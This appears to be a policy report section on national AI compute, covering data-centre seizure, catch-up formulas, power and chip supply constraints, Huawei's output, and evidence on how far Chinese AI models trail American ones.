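In a crisis, a host government might try to seize a foreign company's data centre and use it to train AI models. No government is known to have done this at a large AI site, so its chances can only be judged from what such a site needs. The host controls the land and the power supply, and it could compel some of the local staff to stay. But the foreign operator controls the management software and the accounts, often from another country, and could lock the machines or erase their contents before the host gained control. The host's engineers would then have to install new software and get tens of thousands of servers working together again. A state with a strong cloud industry might manage this in months, but a state that hosts foreign data centres because it has no such industry probably could not.

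Frontier training runs would keep growing while the host restarted the site. A site with 200,000 H100e can complete a 2026 flagship run in three months. If the size of such runs grows fivefold a year, a flagship run about eight months later would take the same site nine months, and runs longer than that are not worthwhile. If the restart took six months, the host would have only about two months left to begin a competitive run. A site five times as large would give it an extra year.

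A state that seized the chips it hosts would struggle to replace broken ones, since the original supplier would be unlikely to cooperate. Washington would probably also retaliate against the whole country. The Bureau of Industry and Security already threatens import restrictions, tighter chip licensing and temporary export bans on the people and companies involved when a government merely tolerates evasion of the November rule. Seizure would therefore leave the state with a fixed stock of chips instead of a growing hosted one, and would yield one or two models at best. It is more credible as a threat to deny the owner use of the site, because the state would only need to switch off the power.

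### How much each kind should count

A tally of usable compute should count each chip for only one state at a time. It is better to calculate separate totals for peace and conflict, because averaging them would hide the largest risk. The weights below are based on judgement. The last column assumes a dispute with the United States, or with another state that controls both the providers and the chip supply.

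| Compute | Weight in ordinary times | Weight in a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Owned by the state's organisations, at home | 1 | 1 at first, with no growth |
| Owned by the state's organisations, abroad | 1 | 0, unless the host would resist pressure |
| Rented by its developers, at home or abroad | 1 until the contract ends | 0 after any notice period |
| Foreign-owned, at home, rented to others | 0 | 0, with a takeover as a separate case |

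In ordinary times, not all the chips a state's companies own are available to it for training AI. Some are rented to foreign customers and count toward those customers' states, and others are busy with other work, such as recommending videos. In a dispute, a government could order its companies to take back some of this capacity. This is a considerable advantage for the United States but of little use to a state whose companies own few chips.

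The dispute total is what matters to a state considering whether to defy a US-backed agreement on frontier AI. For example, a state's companies might own 50,000 H100e at home while its developers rent 100,000 abroad. American companies might own another 300,000 on its territory and rent 20,000 of them to local developers. Customs records would show 350,000 H100e, enough to complete a 2026 flagship run in less than two months. The state's developers could use only 170,000 in ordinary times, and the run would take them three and a half months. In a dispute they would have 50,000, and the run would take a year, by which time the model would be well behind the frontier.

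## How quickly a state can close a gap

While a state adds usable compute, the leader's compute grows too. Two formulas convert a compute gap into years.

### Lag and catch-up time

Let R be the compute gap and g the factor by which the leader's compute grows each year. The compute lag is how many years ago the leader had what the state has now. Each year back divides the leader's compute by g, so

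g^lag = R, which gives compute lag = ln R ÷ ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the state's compute grows by a factor h each year, the gap shrinks by a factor of h/g each year, so

(h/g)^years = R, which gives catch-up time = ln R ÷ ln(h/g)

If h is no larger than g, the state never catches up.

Suppose the leader has 100 times the state's compute, and the leader's compute grows 3.3-fold a year while the state's grows fourfold. The state lags by about 3.9 years but would take about 24 years to catch up.

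The lag is short because the leader multiplied its compute by 100 in less than four years. In an industry growing 20% a year, the same gap would mean a lag of 25 years. Catching up still takes a long time because it depends on how much faster the state grows than the leader, and fourfold annual growth is not much faster than 3.3-fold. After one year, the gap narrows only from 100-fold to 82.5-fold, and the lag shortens by two months. After five years, the gap is still 38-fold. A government can therefore truthfully say that it is less than four years behind and growing faster than the leader, even if it has little prospect of catching up.

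| Compute gap | Leader's yearly growth | State's yearly growth | Compute lag | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3-fold | 4-fold | 3.9 years | 24 years |
| 100 | 2.5-fold | 4-fold | 5.0 years | 9.8 years |
| 7 | 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 2.1 years | 10.7 years |
| 7 | 2.5-fold | 2.5-fold | 2.1 years | Never |

When the leader slows down, the lag grows but the trailing state needs less time to catch up (see the first two rows), so a growing lag is not always a bad sign for that state.

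The second formula holds only if both growth rates stay constant, which is hard to believe over decades. If the state's stock quadrupled every year for 24 years, it would grow more than 200 trillion times. A catch-up time that long means that the state will not catch up at a rate close to its present one.

### The share of new chips

A state with little compute can easily grow fast, so its recent growth can make its catch-up time look too short. Suppose a state with no AI chips starts buying 1% of the world's new compute every year, while the United States takes 78%, its share in the first half of 2026, and the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year.

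| Time since first purchase | State's share of world stock | State's growth over the year | Gap with the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.60% | – | 126 |
| 2 years | 0.84% | 3.5-fold | 92 |
| 3 years | 0.94% | 2.8-fold | 83 |
| Long run | 1% | 2.5-fold | 78 |

The gap never falls below a factor of 78, because it settles at the ratio between the two countries' shares of new chips. Extrapolating from the second year would wrongly suggest that the state catches up in about 14 years. To catch up, a state must keep raising its share.

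Europe may be heading for a similar result. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project on the continent's future in AI, estimates that European AI compute will grow from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 gigawatts in 2031. Europe's share of the world total would still be slightly above 5%, about what it is now. The forecast assumes that companies and governments will build most of what they have announced.

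In 2026, 1% of the world's new compute is about 300,000 H100e. At the cost and efficiency of Colossus 2, a state would need roughly $10 billion and 255 megawatts for the hardware alone. It would then have to buy about 2.5 times as much compute the next year to keep its 1% share.

### Power and permits

Connecting a large site to the grid can take longer than building it. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists reported waits of up to ten years in the Netherlands, up to seven in Germany and five to seven in the United Kingdom. It gives one to three years for the United States, though waits in northern Virginia reach seven. Equipment is also scarce. Large transformers take more than two years on average to arrive in North America, and sometimes five.

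Many American developers avoid the wait by generating power on site, usually with gas turbines, until the grid connection is ready. Among the large American sites in Epoch AI's survey, those that relied mainly on their own power took 13 months on average from the start of the project to first operation, compared with 25 months for those that relied on the grid. Latecomers may find this harder to do, because large turbines now take two to three years or more to arrive, and GE Vernova, one of the biggest manufacturers, has sold out through 2028.

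Governments have more influence over electricity supply than over most other constraints. The United Arab Emirates can tell its state-owned utilities to put AI data centres first. Texas lets new power plants connect before all the necessary grid upgrades are complete and limits their output when the lines are full. A new plant there typically waits two to three years for its connection, while one in another American state usually waits five to seven.

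### What a year's delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues compared delay with other costs by building a financial model of a new 100-megawatt data centre in each of ten countries and calculating its value. In the model, a large technology company funds the data centre from its own profits, at a cost of capital of 6% a year after inflation. The company rents out Nvidia GB200 chips, initially at $10 per chip-hour, and replaces them every four years. The chips are in use 70% of the time. The data centre runs for twelve years and then has a resale value of eight times its average yearly earnings. The results are the average of two cases, one in which the data centre waits for a grid connection and one in which it starts on gas power.

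An American site of this kind is worth roughly $10 billion over its life. The model gives these losses for several changes:

| Change | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, with 60% passed on to the buyer | $172 million |

Discounting accounts for most of the cost of delay. At a discount rate of 6% a year, income that arrives a year late is worth 5.7% less, or about $570 million on $10 billion. Electricity matters less because it costs under 5% of the site's yearly revenue in the model's main case. Chips and other computing equipment make up most of the investment, and they cost about the same everywhere.

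The United Arab Emirates comes first in the ranking, with a site worth about 3.5% more than an American one. The United States is second, Finland and Canada come next, India is fifth and Germany is last. The order largely follows how long a project takes from approval to first operation. By the study's estimate, that is 22 months in the Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. An extra year would drop the United States to fifth, while saving a year would lift India to second. The main ranking does not account for the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. In a scenario where a long war delays Emirati projects by a year and raises insurance and building costs, the Emirates falls to sixth.

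The claim that speed matters more than electricity prices depends on how much each varies. Doubling the price costs less than a year's delay would, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that British industrial electricity costs about three times as much as American. The loss in the model rises in proportion to the price, so an American site paying three times as much would lose about $880 million, more than it would lose from a year's delay. Expensive power may therefore set Britain back as much as slow construction does.

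The assumed rent of $10 an hour for a GB200 also raises the estimated value of speed. If a GB200 counts as 2.5 H100e, like a B200, that rent is $4 per H100e, about twice what Anthropic probably paid in 2024. With lower rents, a delay would cost less and electricity would take a larger share of revenue. The researchers have only moderate-to-low confidence in the timelines outside the United States, and they base the estimate for grid-connected sites in India mainly on two projects by one company. The timelines also start once a project has its main permits, so they leave out the time spent getting them, which may be much of the delay in slow countries.

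A state trying to close a compute gap loses far more from a year's delay than the 5% an investor loses. If the world's stock of computing power grows 2.5-fold in that year, the same chips will give the state only 40% of the share they would have given it without the delay. Newer chips can make up some of the loss, since they do more arithmetic with the same electricity.

### Money and trust

Cheap electricity has not brought many data centres to the countries that have it. In the World Bank working paper *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, Lokshin (2026) models trade in compute among 85 countries. The model estimates the cost of an hour of GPU time in each country from the prices of hardware, electricity and buildings, corrected for energy subsidies. It adds penalties for network delay and for buyers' distrust of the seller's country.

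Hardware makes up about 90% of the cost of producing computing power and sells at a world price, so production costs differ by only 12–20% between countries. Kyrgyzstan has the lowest costs but only 5 megawatts of data centres and almost no foreign investment in them. Malaysia, India and Brazil attract the most investment among developing countries, although their costs are only average.

Higher financing costs can easily cancel the benefit of cheap power. A local company in a developing country may face a cost of capital 10 percentage points higher than a large Western cloud company. According to Lokshin, that adds about $0.29 to the cost of each GPU-hour, roughly four times the difference in electricity costs among the twenty cheapest producers. Distrust among buyers in rich countries removes nearly all the remaining export potential. Lokshin concludes that the binding constraint is institutional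 credibility, which includes enforceable data rules, stable regulation, reliable power contracts, access to finance and political alignment with the buyers.

Credibility has little role in the Carnegie model because the model assumes that all ten countries have the same cost of capital and earn the same revenue. They differ only in speed, taxes, and the costs of building and running a site. The World Bank model covers many countries that investors would not consider on those terms. The two findings are compatible if credibility determines whether a large project gets funding and speed determines how much a funded project earns. Delay is also more costly when capital is expensive. Income that arrives a year late loses 14% of its value when capital costs 16% a year, compared with 5.7% when it costs 6%.

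A government that builds compute for its own developers doesn't need the trust of foreign customers, so part of Lokshin's result doesn't apply to it. It still needs affordable loans or a large budget, and the supplier's government must trust it enough to allow the sale. It would also struggle to match private American spending. The biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute in 2026, and $10 billion a year, which few states could sustain, is about 1.5% of that.

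A state needs more than money to close a gap. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire reports that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors. He attributes the difference mainly to China's lack of chips.

### The queue for chips

A state with electricity, money and permission to buy chips still has to wait behind customers who ordered earlier. In 2026 the main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory in accelerators. Nvidia buys its HBM from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

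The Korea Daily's *memory semiconductor LTA* (2026) reports that Samsung has sold all the HBM it will make in 2027. Customers want more than twice as much HBM as SK Hynix can supply. SK Hynix has signed contracts with 14 customers, including the big cloud companies, and has committed more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity. Counting the deals still under negotiation, it has effectively sold its HBM and ordinary memory through 2029. The contracts typically last five years, and such agreements can include deposits.

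Even early buyers got less than they wanted. 鲍, in *报道：存储三大原厂“2027年产能已提前售罄”* ("Report: the three big memory makers have already sold out their 2027 capacity"), relays estimates from August 2026 that memory makers could usually offer 60–70% of what a buyer had planned to get. July and August were the key months for dividing up the 2027 supply, but some companies did not know this. According to one industry source, those that did know kept quiet because they feared that more buyers would reduce their own share.

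Most states would buy finished accelerators, not memory, so they depend on how the chip designers allocate supply. A late buyer may have to pay more, accept an older model, rent from a company that ordered in time, or ask the American government to help it get an allocation. Most extra chips for one state would otherwise go to other buyers because, as Europe 2031 notes, the supply chain is already near full capacity.

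The longer a state waits, the smaller a given order of chips becomes relative to the compute the world adds each year. An order for 300,000 H100e is about 1% of the compute added in 2026. If yearly additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the same order would be less than 0.1% of additions in 2029.

The shortage could end sooner than the manufacturers expect. *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026) reports that SK Hynix expects it to last through 2030, but the company had an 80% operating margin that quarter and benefits when customers fear running out. The market research firm TrendForce expects new factories to start adding significant supply around 2028. Some investors already worry about a glut, and at the end of October SK Hynix shares were 52.5% below their one-year high. But The Korea Daily reports that Samsung's extra investment in 2027 is unlikely to add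 much to its output even in 2028. A state that orders now probably should not count on ample supply before 2028.

### Making chips at home

A state that cannot buy enough chips could try to make its own, but China's experience shows that this is slow. China has gone furthest, spending more than $150 billion on its chip industry since 2014.

Epoch AI forecasts that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips, equal to 880,000 H100e, and Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100e. Huawei would produce about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but less than 4% as much compute. Even at the extremes of the forecast's uncertainty, the compute figure reaches only 6%.

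Much of this output depends on foreign memory that Huawei may be unable to replace:

| Memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, possibly Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM, stockpiled before export controls or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The stockpile will probably run out this year. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei could make about 1 million H100e in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI splits the difference between the two companies into two factors:

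Nvidia's compute ÷ Huawei's compute = ratio of usable HBM × ratio of compute per gigabyte of HBM

This gives about 200 for 2026 (73 × 2.7) and about 100 for 2028 (11 × 9). Chinese factories will make much more memory by 2028, but Nvidia's chips will be even further ahead. Export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, and Huawei's manufacturing partner SMIC can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as Nvidia's supplier TSMC.

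Several assumptions could change the forecast:

- **Slower memory.** The 1% leaves out chips without HBM, which make up half of Huawei's production in 2026. Each has about half the eight-bit speed of an H100, so together they add about 375,000 H100e. With the chips that use Chinese HBM, that comes to about 2% of Nvidia's output in 2026. Huawei's published plans through 2029 do not include more chips of this kind, but a shortage could change them.
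- **Smuggling.** If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as China could supply it in 2028, its output would reach about 11% of Nvidia's. The memory would cost over $40 billion, and Epoch AI considers so large a flow implausible.
- **Chinese memory production.** The forecast assumes that China's main memory maker, CXMT, will raise its HBM capacity from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 two years later. In a very optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes 12–18 million H100e, still only 12–18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.
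- **The measure.** Huawei does better on memory bandwidth, which matters more for running models than for training them. By that measure it reaches 3.2% of Nvidia's output in 2028 with Chinese HBM alone.

In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack layers of logic, which would fit more transistors into a chip without better lithography. It does not expect to use this method in an Ascend chip until 2030, about two years after Nvidia is likely to ship its own stacked chips.

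An earlier forecast by McGuire put Huawei's output too low in its main case, but its "aggressive" case has been close to later estimates. For 2025, the main case had Huawei making 400,000 chips and the aggressive case 800,000, which matches Epoch AI's current estimate. For 2026, the aggressive case put Huawei's compute at about 4% of Nvidia's, close to the current forecast, and the main case put it at about half that. Even the higher share is small, because Nvidia's output is growing so fast.

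Trends in chip performance have been a worse guide. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (July 2025) found that the best Chinese chip had narrowed Nvidia's lead in sixteen-bit speed from about tenfold in 2018 to threefold. They still expected China to stay at least one generation behind because of its weaker manufacturing and software. Epoch AI now puts the gap at about sevenfold in speed at four-bit precision, which newer chips use to run models, and expects it to reach 17.5-fold in 2027. These figures are not directly comparable because the number formats differ, but China is no longer catching up in performance per chip.

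Imports could change China's position faster than domestic production. McGuire estimated that importing 3 million Nvidia H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make domestically in any year before 2028 or 2029. Imports have probably fallen well short of that so far, because Washington had approved fewer than 1 million chips by May and many H200s got no further than Hong Kong.

If Huawei were China's only source of new chips in 2026, the country's stock would grow 1.45-fold, from about 2 million H100e to 2.9 million. If the American stock grew 2.5-fold over the same year, it would go from about 7 times China's to about 12 times. Other Chinese chipmakers, smuggled chips and licensed imports will make the real gap smaller, but China can't close it this decade with its own chips unless several of the forecast's assumptions are wrong.

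### Announced and delivered capacity

Governments often announce compute years before anyone can use it. The Carnegie study gives several examples:

| Project | Plan | Progress or forecast |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Abilene site, Texas | First phase of 147 MW | Running after 13 months; about 100,000 GB200 chips on site by December 2025 |
| Colt, Mumbai | 100 MW | Opened six years after Colt bought the land |
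| European Union "AI gigafactories" | Several very large sites | 76 expressions of interest by June 2025; no construction a year later |
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | First phase of 1.4 GW | Likely to finish by January 2028, about two and a half years after the announcement |
| Northumberland, England | 720 MW | Due to open in 2030 and finish in 2036 |

Only the Texas and Mumbai sites had opened, so the other rows compare only plans. The timelines also start at different points. The Carnegie model uses timelines of about three and a half years for Colt's Indian projects, which suggests that much of the six years in Mumbai passed between the land purchase and the start of the project. Phillips-Robins and colleagues themselves call the Northumberland case extreme.

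American projects also fall behind schedule, as Epoch AI's lower projection for Cedar Rapids shows. But American developers have so many sites under construction that a delay at one has little effect on the national total. A state whose plans depend on one or two large projects is more vulnerable to delays. If its only site opens two years late, its developers may miss an entire generation of models.

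No public dataset follows enough national projects from announcement to completion to give a reliable success rate. Requests for grid connections give a rough idea of how many plans are serious. The Carnegie study cites reports from industry insiders that about two-thirds of data centres' requests for power disappear once developers have to pay. A forecast of a state's compute should therefore give most weight to projects whose developers have paid for the power connection and ordered the chips.

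## What a compute shortfall does to models: the evidence from China

China has a fraction of America's compute, yet its best models trail the American ones by months. No other state has both a large measured shortfall and models near the frontier, so China's record is the main evidence on how far a shortage of compute holds a country back.

### The size of the shortfall

Customs records indicate that the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, or between five and ten times as much allowing for uncertainty about smuggling. Estimates from autumn 2026 fall within that range. Dan Wang's *America and China*, a November essay published by Freedom Frequency, gives a ratio of about seven and says that the gap is widening. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, gives about nine. Anthropic's policy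 paper *2028* (2026) cites a study that gives 11, but only if Washington tightens its restrictions on Chinese access to American chips.

The gap in spending is a little smaller. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* estimates that China's AI build-out is 15–20% the size of the American one. Rhodium expects Chinese capital spending on AI to double to $139 billion in 2026 and then grow by less than 40% in 2027. Chinese buyers of Nvidia's H20s have also gotten less compute per dollar.

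American export controls only partly explain the shortfall. In written testimony to Congress, Kyle Chan also blames limited capital. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. The developer Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI (2026), the American government's centre for testing AI models. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $9 billion by the end of that year. Beijing adds to the shortfall by restricting purchases of Nvidia chips so that developers will buy domestic ones.

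National ratios do not show how much compute one developer has compared with another. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Dividing OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 by 3.5 gives 500,000 H100e, a quarter of China's whole stock. Probably only a company as large as Alibaba or ByteDance could have that much. Start-ups are further behind. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that OpenAI has 5–10% of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek barely 1%. These ratios may overstate the gap in usable compute, because Chinese developers also rent Nvidia chips abroad. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reports that an American agency began mapping these rentals after Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 in July.

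### How far Chinese models trail

Most estimates put Chinese models six to nine months behind American ones, the range in Wang's essay. In May 2026 CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI used nine tests covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of the tests had unpublished questions, so developers could not have trained on the answers.

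On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14. Epoch AI also found that every model at the frontier in those years was American. The index assumes that a model's score on a test depends on the model's capability, the test's difficulty and a slope, which measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones:

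expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. A statistical fit finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best match all the known scores. The models don't all need scores on the same tests.

Kimi K3 led some observers to conclude that the lag had almost disappeared. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that the model had "all but erased" the American lead, citing front-end coding tests in which it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A Stanford study quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* reached a similar conclusion about Chinese AI in general.

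The measured lag depends heavily on the choice of tests. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) found the American models that scored just above and just below Kimi K3 and counted the months since their release. The lag was 1.2 to 1.6 months on an index from the company Artificial Analysis and 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short programming jobs, which suit Kimi K3. The model did much worse on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, where it scored below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

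The ECI result is provisional. scaling01 calculated Kimi K3's score of 155.5 from early results, some published by Moonshot, and gave it a 90% range of 153.9 to 158.2. Older models' scores also change when Epoch AI refits the index. The figures given earlier in this report put GPT-5.3 Codex at 156.2, slightly above Kimi K3, which would make the lag 5.3 to 7.1 months.

A lag in months can also look small when the gap in points is large. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points. The record score had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, a rate at which 8 points would take seven months. The record rises in jumps, so a model that scores just below a recent jump can be only a few months behind and still be far below the current record.

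These lags all measure how long ago American models had the capability that Chinese models have now. scaling01 also estimated how long Chinese models would take to reach the level of Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released to selected partners in April 2026. The central estimate was 8.6 months from that release if Moonshot stayed on its own trend, and 11 months on the trend for Chinese models as a whole. Moonshot's scores were rising by about 14 points a year and Anthropic's by 18, or 25 with Mythos Preview included, so China would not catch up on those trends.

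### Why a tenfold gap can produce a short lag

The compute lag formula in the previous section leaves out better training methods, which let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Suppose the leader's compute grows by a factor g each year and better methods make each unit of compute s times as productive. If both countries have the same methods, then

(g × s)^lag = R, which gives capability lag = ln R ÷ (ln g + ln s)

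where R is the compute gap. With fourfold growth in compute and threefold growth in efficiency, a tenfold gap produces a lag of ln 10 ÷ ln 12 = 0.93 years, or about 11 months. Without any progress in methods it would be 20 months. The follower benefits because it trains with this year's methods, while the leader had to use last year's methods when its compute was as small as the follower's is now.

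Fourfold annual growth in compute is a reasonable assumption for a leading developer. The compute used in training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and outside forecasters expect OpenAI's and Anthropic's total compute to grow fourfold in 2026. National stocks of compute grow more slowly, by about 2.5-fold a year.

The efficiency figure is less certain. Mertens and colleagues found that better shared methods had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. That is 3.6-fold a year over the 19 months between the two releases, or 2.3-fold a year over the full 29 months of their data. Threefold is a fair middle value, but it may be too low for recent years because their main sample excluded reasoning models. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared.

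The table gives the predicted lag for three compute gaps at different growth rates.

| Compute gap | Compute 4-fold, efficiency 3-fold | Compute 5-fold, efficiency 3.6-fold | Compute 2.5-fold, efficiency 2.3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 6 months | 5 months | 9 months |
| 7 | 9 months | 8 months | 13 months |
| 10 | 11 months | 10 months | 16 months |

Whether the national gap is sevenfold or tenfold changes the predicted lag by only about two months at the central rates. It matters more whether the comparison is between national compute stocks or individual developers. Parrack's ratio of 3.5 gives a predicted lag of six months. AI Futures Project's shares for OpenAI and DeepSeek differ by a factor of five to ten, which gives a predicted lag of eight to 11 months. CAISI measured a lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

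Individual developers are a better comparison than countries because a Chinese company competes against one American company's chips, not the whole national stock. It may also be able to gather enough chips for a large training run even when China is short of them. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) makes this point, arguing that export controls affect a whole ecosystem more easily than a single run. A 2026 flagship run would occupy only about a tenth of China's end-2025 stock for three months. The shortage has more effect on experiments, serving users and the number of developers that can attempt such a run.

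Some Chinese models have done better than the formula predicts. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking took 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and its speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 16 times as much. The formula predicts a lag of 13 months for a 16-fold gap, but Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 in November 2025, less than seven months after OpenAI's o3 passed that level. The compute used for a final training run is a loose guide to capability. Grok 4 took about 100 times as much compute as a model that Alibaba released the same month, and it scored only 2 points higher.

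Chinese developers may also be closer to the frontier than their own research would have brought them, because they can learn from American models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and Anthropic makes the same accusation. scaling01 noticed that Chinese scores on the Artificial Analysis index began rising faster than American ones between August and October 2025 and suggests distillation as one cause, but notes that catching up is easier when others have shown what works. Kimi K3's uneven abilities may be another sign of distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain the model's weakness at offensive cyber tasks, although CAISI based its overall cyber score on a single test with 41 tasks.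 Nobody has measured how many months distillation takes off China's lag. If it takes off several, a crackdown would lengthen the lag without any change in compute, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the lag could reach nine months.

### Why the lag may understate the gap

Release dates do not show when a developer first had a capability. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees could use Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026. The public first got access to a model of about that level in June, three and a half months later, when Fable 5 was released. Parrack reports that OpenAI has since cancelled a release, one of several setbacks that delayed the company by weeks to months.

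Chinese developers also test models before releasing them, so only the difference between the two countries' delays adds to the lag. scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing in the United States could account for about a month. The difference would be larger for models that American companies hold back because they are dangerous. scaling01 guessed in July that Anthropic and OpenAI had already finished training much larger successors.

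A country that matches a rival's model months later may still be able to run far fewer copies of it. With nine times as much compute as China, the United States could run about nine times as many copies of an equally good model. Parrack argues that the ratio could rise to 17. If the United States has 9 units of compute and China has 1, and each spends half a unit on research, they have 8.5 and 0.5 left for other uses. This calculation assumes American developers together spend only as much on research as China does. If five developers each spent half a unit, the ratio would be 13.

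Compute may also become more important for research. People still do much of the work of inventing better methods, and China has many able researchers. As AI systems take over more of that work, a developer with more chips can run more AI researchers as well as more experiments. Parrack estimates that if both sides had equally capable AI, a 3.5-fold compute advantage would make research about 1.9 times as fast. Research speed would rise with roughly the square root of compute because much research has to happen in sequence.

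The formula shows how this would affect the lag. Suppose the leader's efficiency grows threefold a year, while the follower, working 1.9 times as slowly and learning nothing from the leader, improves 1.8-fold. The leader's combined advantage in compute and methods would then grow about 1.7-fold a year, even if the compute gap stayed the same. With a starting gap of 3.5, a six-month lag would grow to 11 months after two years. If the follower could copy every new method immediately, the lag would stay at six months. AI research therefore makes secrecy more valuable. Parrack warns that China could take much or all of the American lead by stealing models or methods, and says that American developers are not on course to stop a state from doing so.

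Anthropic's paper, published in May 2026, describes two versions of 2028. In one, Washington has closed the loopholes in its chip controls and disrupted distillation, and democracies have adopted AI faster. Anthropic says such action could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the other, the loopholes remain and Chinese developers reach or overtake the frontier using American compute. Anthropic argues that extra compute lets developers run the experiments that produce better methods, so an advantage in chips becomes a lasting advantage in models.

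A 12-month lead is plausible on the assumptions above. They give a lead of 11 months by 2028 if the compute gap stays constant, or about 16 months if the gap instead grows 1.7-fold a year, as it would if Huawei were China's only source of new chips. A 24-month lead would need a 144-fold advantage in compute and methods combined, which is much harder to reach in two years.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends, because they would leave its Chinese competitors with fewer chips and make it harder for them to learn from its models. The paper also cites Chinese executives who say the chip shortage holds them back, but they have an interest too, since they want to buy the chips. The measured lag and the compute estimates are better evidence than either side's statements. Washington has since adopted part of what Anthropic recommends by restricting rented compute in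 November, so the next year of Chinese releases will partly test Anthropic's forecast.

### How China could narrow the gap

China could put more of its compute into a single project. AI Futures Project describes a scenario in which China has 15% of the world's compute and gives two-thirds of it to one national effort, while American compute is spread among many companies. A project with two-thirds of China's stock at the end of 2025 would have been one of the largest in the world, with about 1.3 million H100e, more than Anthropic had and less than Google DeepMind had.

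Pooling would achieve less at the end of 2026 because the American fleets have grown so fast. Huawei's forecast output and the estimated unrecorded imports would bring China's stock to about 3.5 million H100e. Pooling two-thirds of that would give 2.3 million, a third of the 7 million that forecasts imply for OpenAI. With a threefold gap, the predicted lag is about five months, compared with eight to 11 months for a developer with DeepSeek's share. Pooling could bring China closer to the frontier but probably not into the lead. The United States could respond by pooling its own compute, which would return the gap to the ratio between the two countries' total stocks.

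A national project would also face practical difficulties. China's chips come from several manufacturers and are spread over many sites, and even Horinger, one of the largest, has only the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s. Separate sites can run research experiments, but a large training run would have to link them. Electricity is less of a problem, since Wang reports that China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, ten times as much as the United States.

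Pooling would also take chips from developers that now compete with one another. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American labs with a changing group of dozens in China and treats that variety as a strength. The most impressive Chinese models have come from different companies at different times. If China's government had chosen one national champion in 2024, it might not have picked DeepSeek or Moonshot.

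Scarcity may also push Chinese developers to find more efficient methods. Epoch AI's data offer some support: Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored about 145 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b about 140, though they took almost the same compute to train and came out within two weeks of each other in 2025. However, OpenAI's model was a free release well below the company's best, and either company may have used a stronger model's outputs. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, but this concerns the cost of using models, not training them. scaling01 reports that Kimi K3 uses more computation than American models to reason through a problem, which points the other way.

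A follower's more efficient methods narrow the gap only while the leader lacks them. At the central growth rates, a private method that doubled efficiency would shorten the lag by 3.3 months. Once the method became public, American developers could apply it to their larger stock of chips, and the lag would return to its previous length. Anthropic adds that finding such methods takes compute. Scarcity may explain why Chinese developers do well with limited compute, but there is little evidence that it makes their research faster than that of competitors with more.

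### What the Chinese case implies for other states

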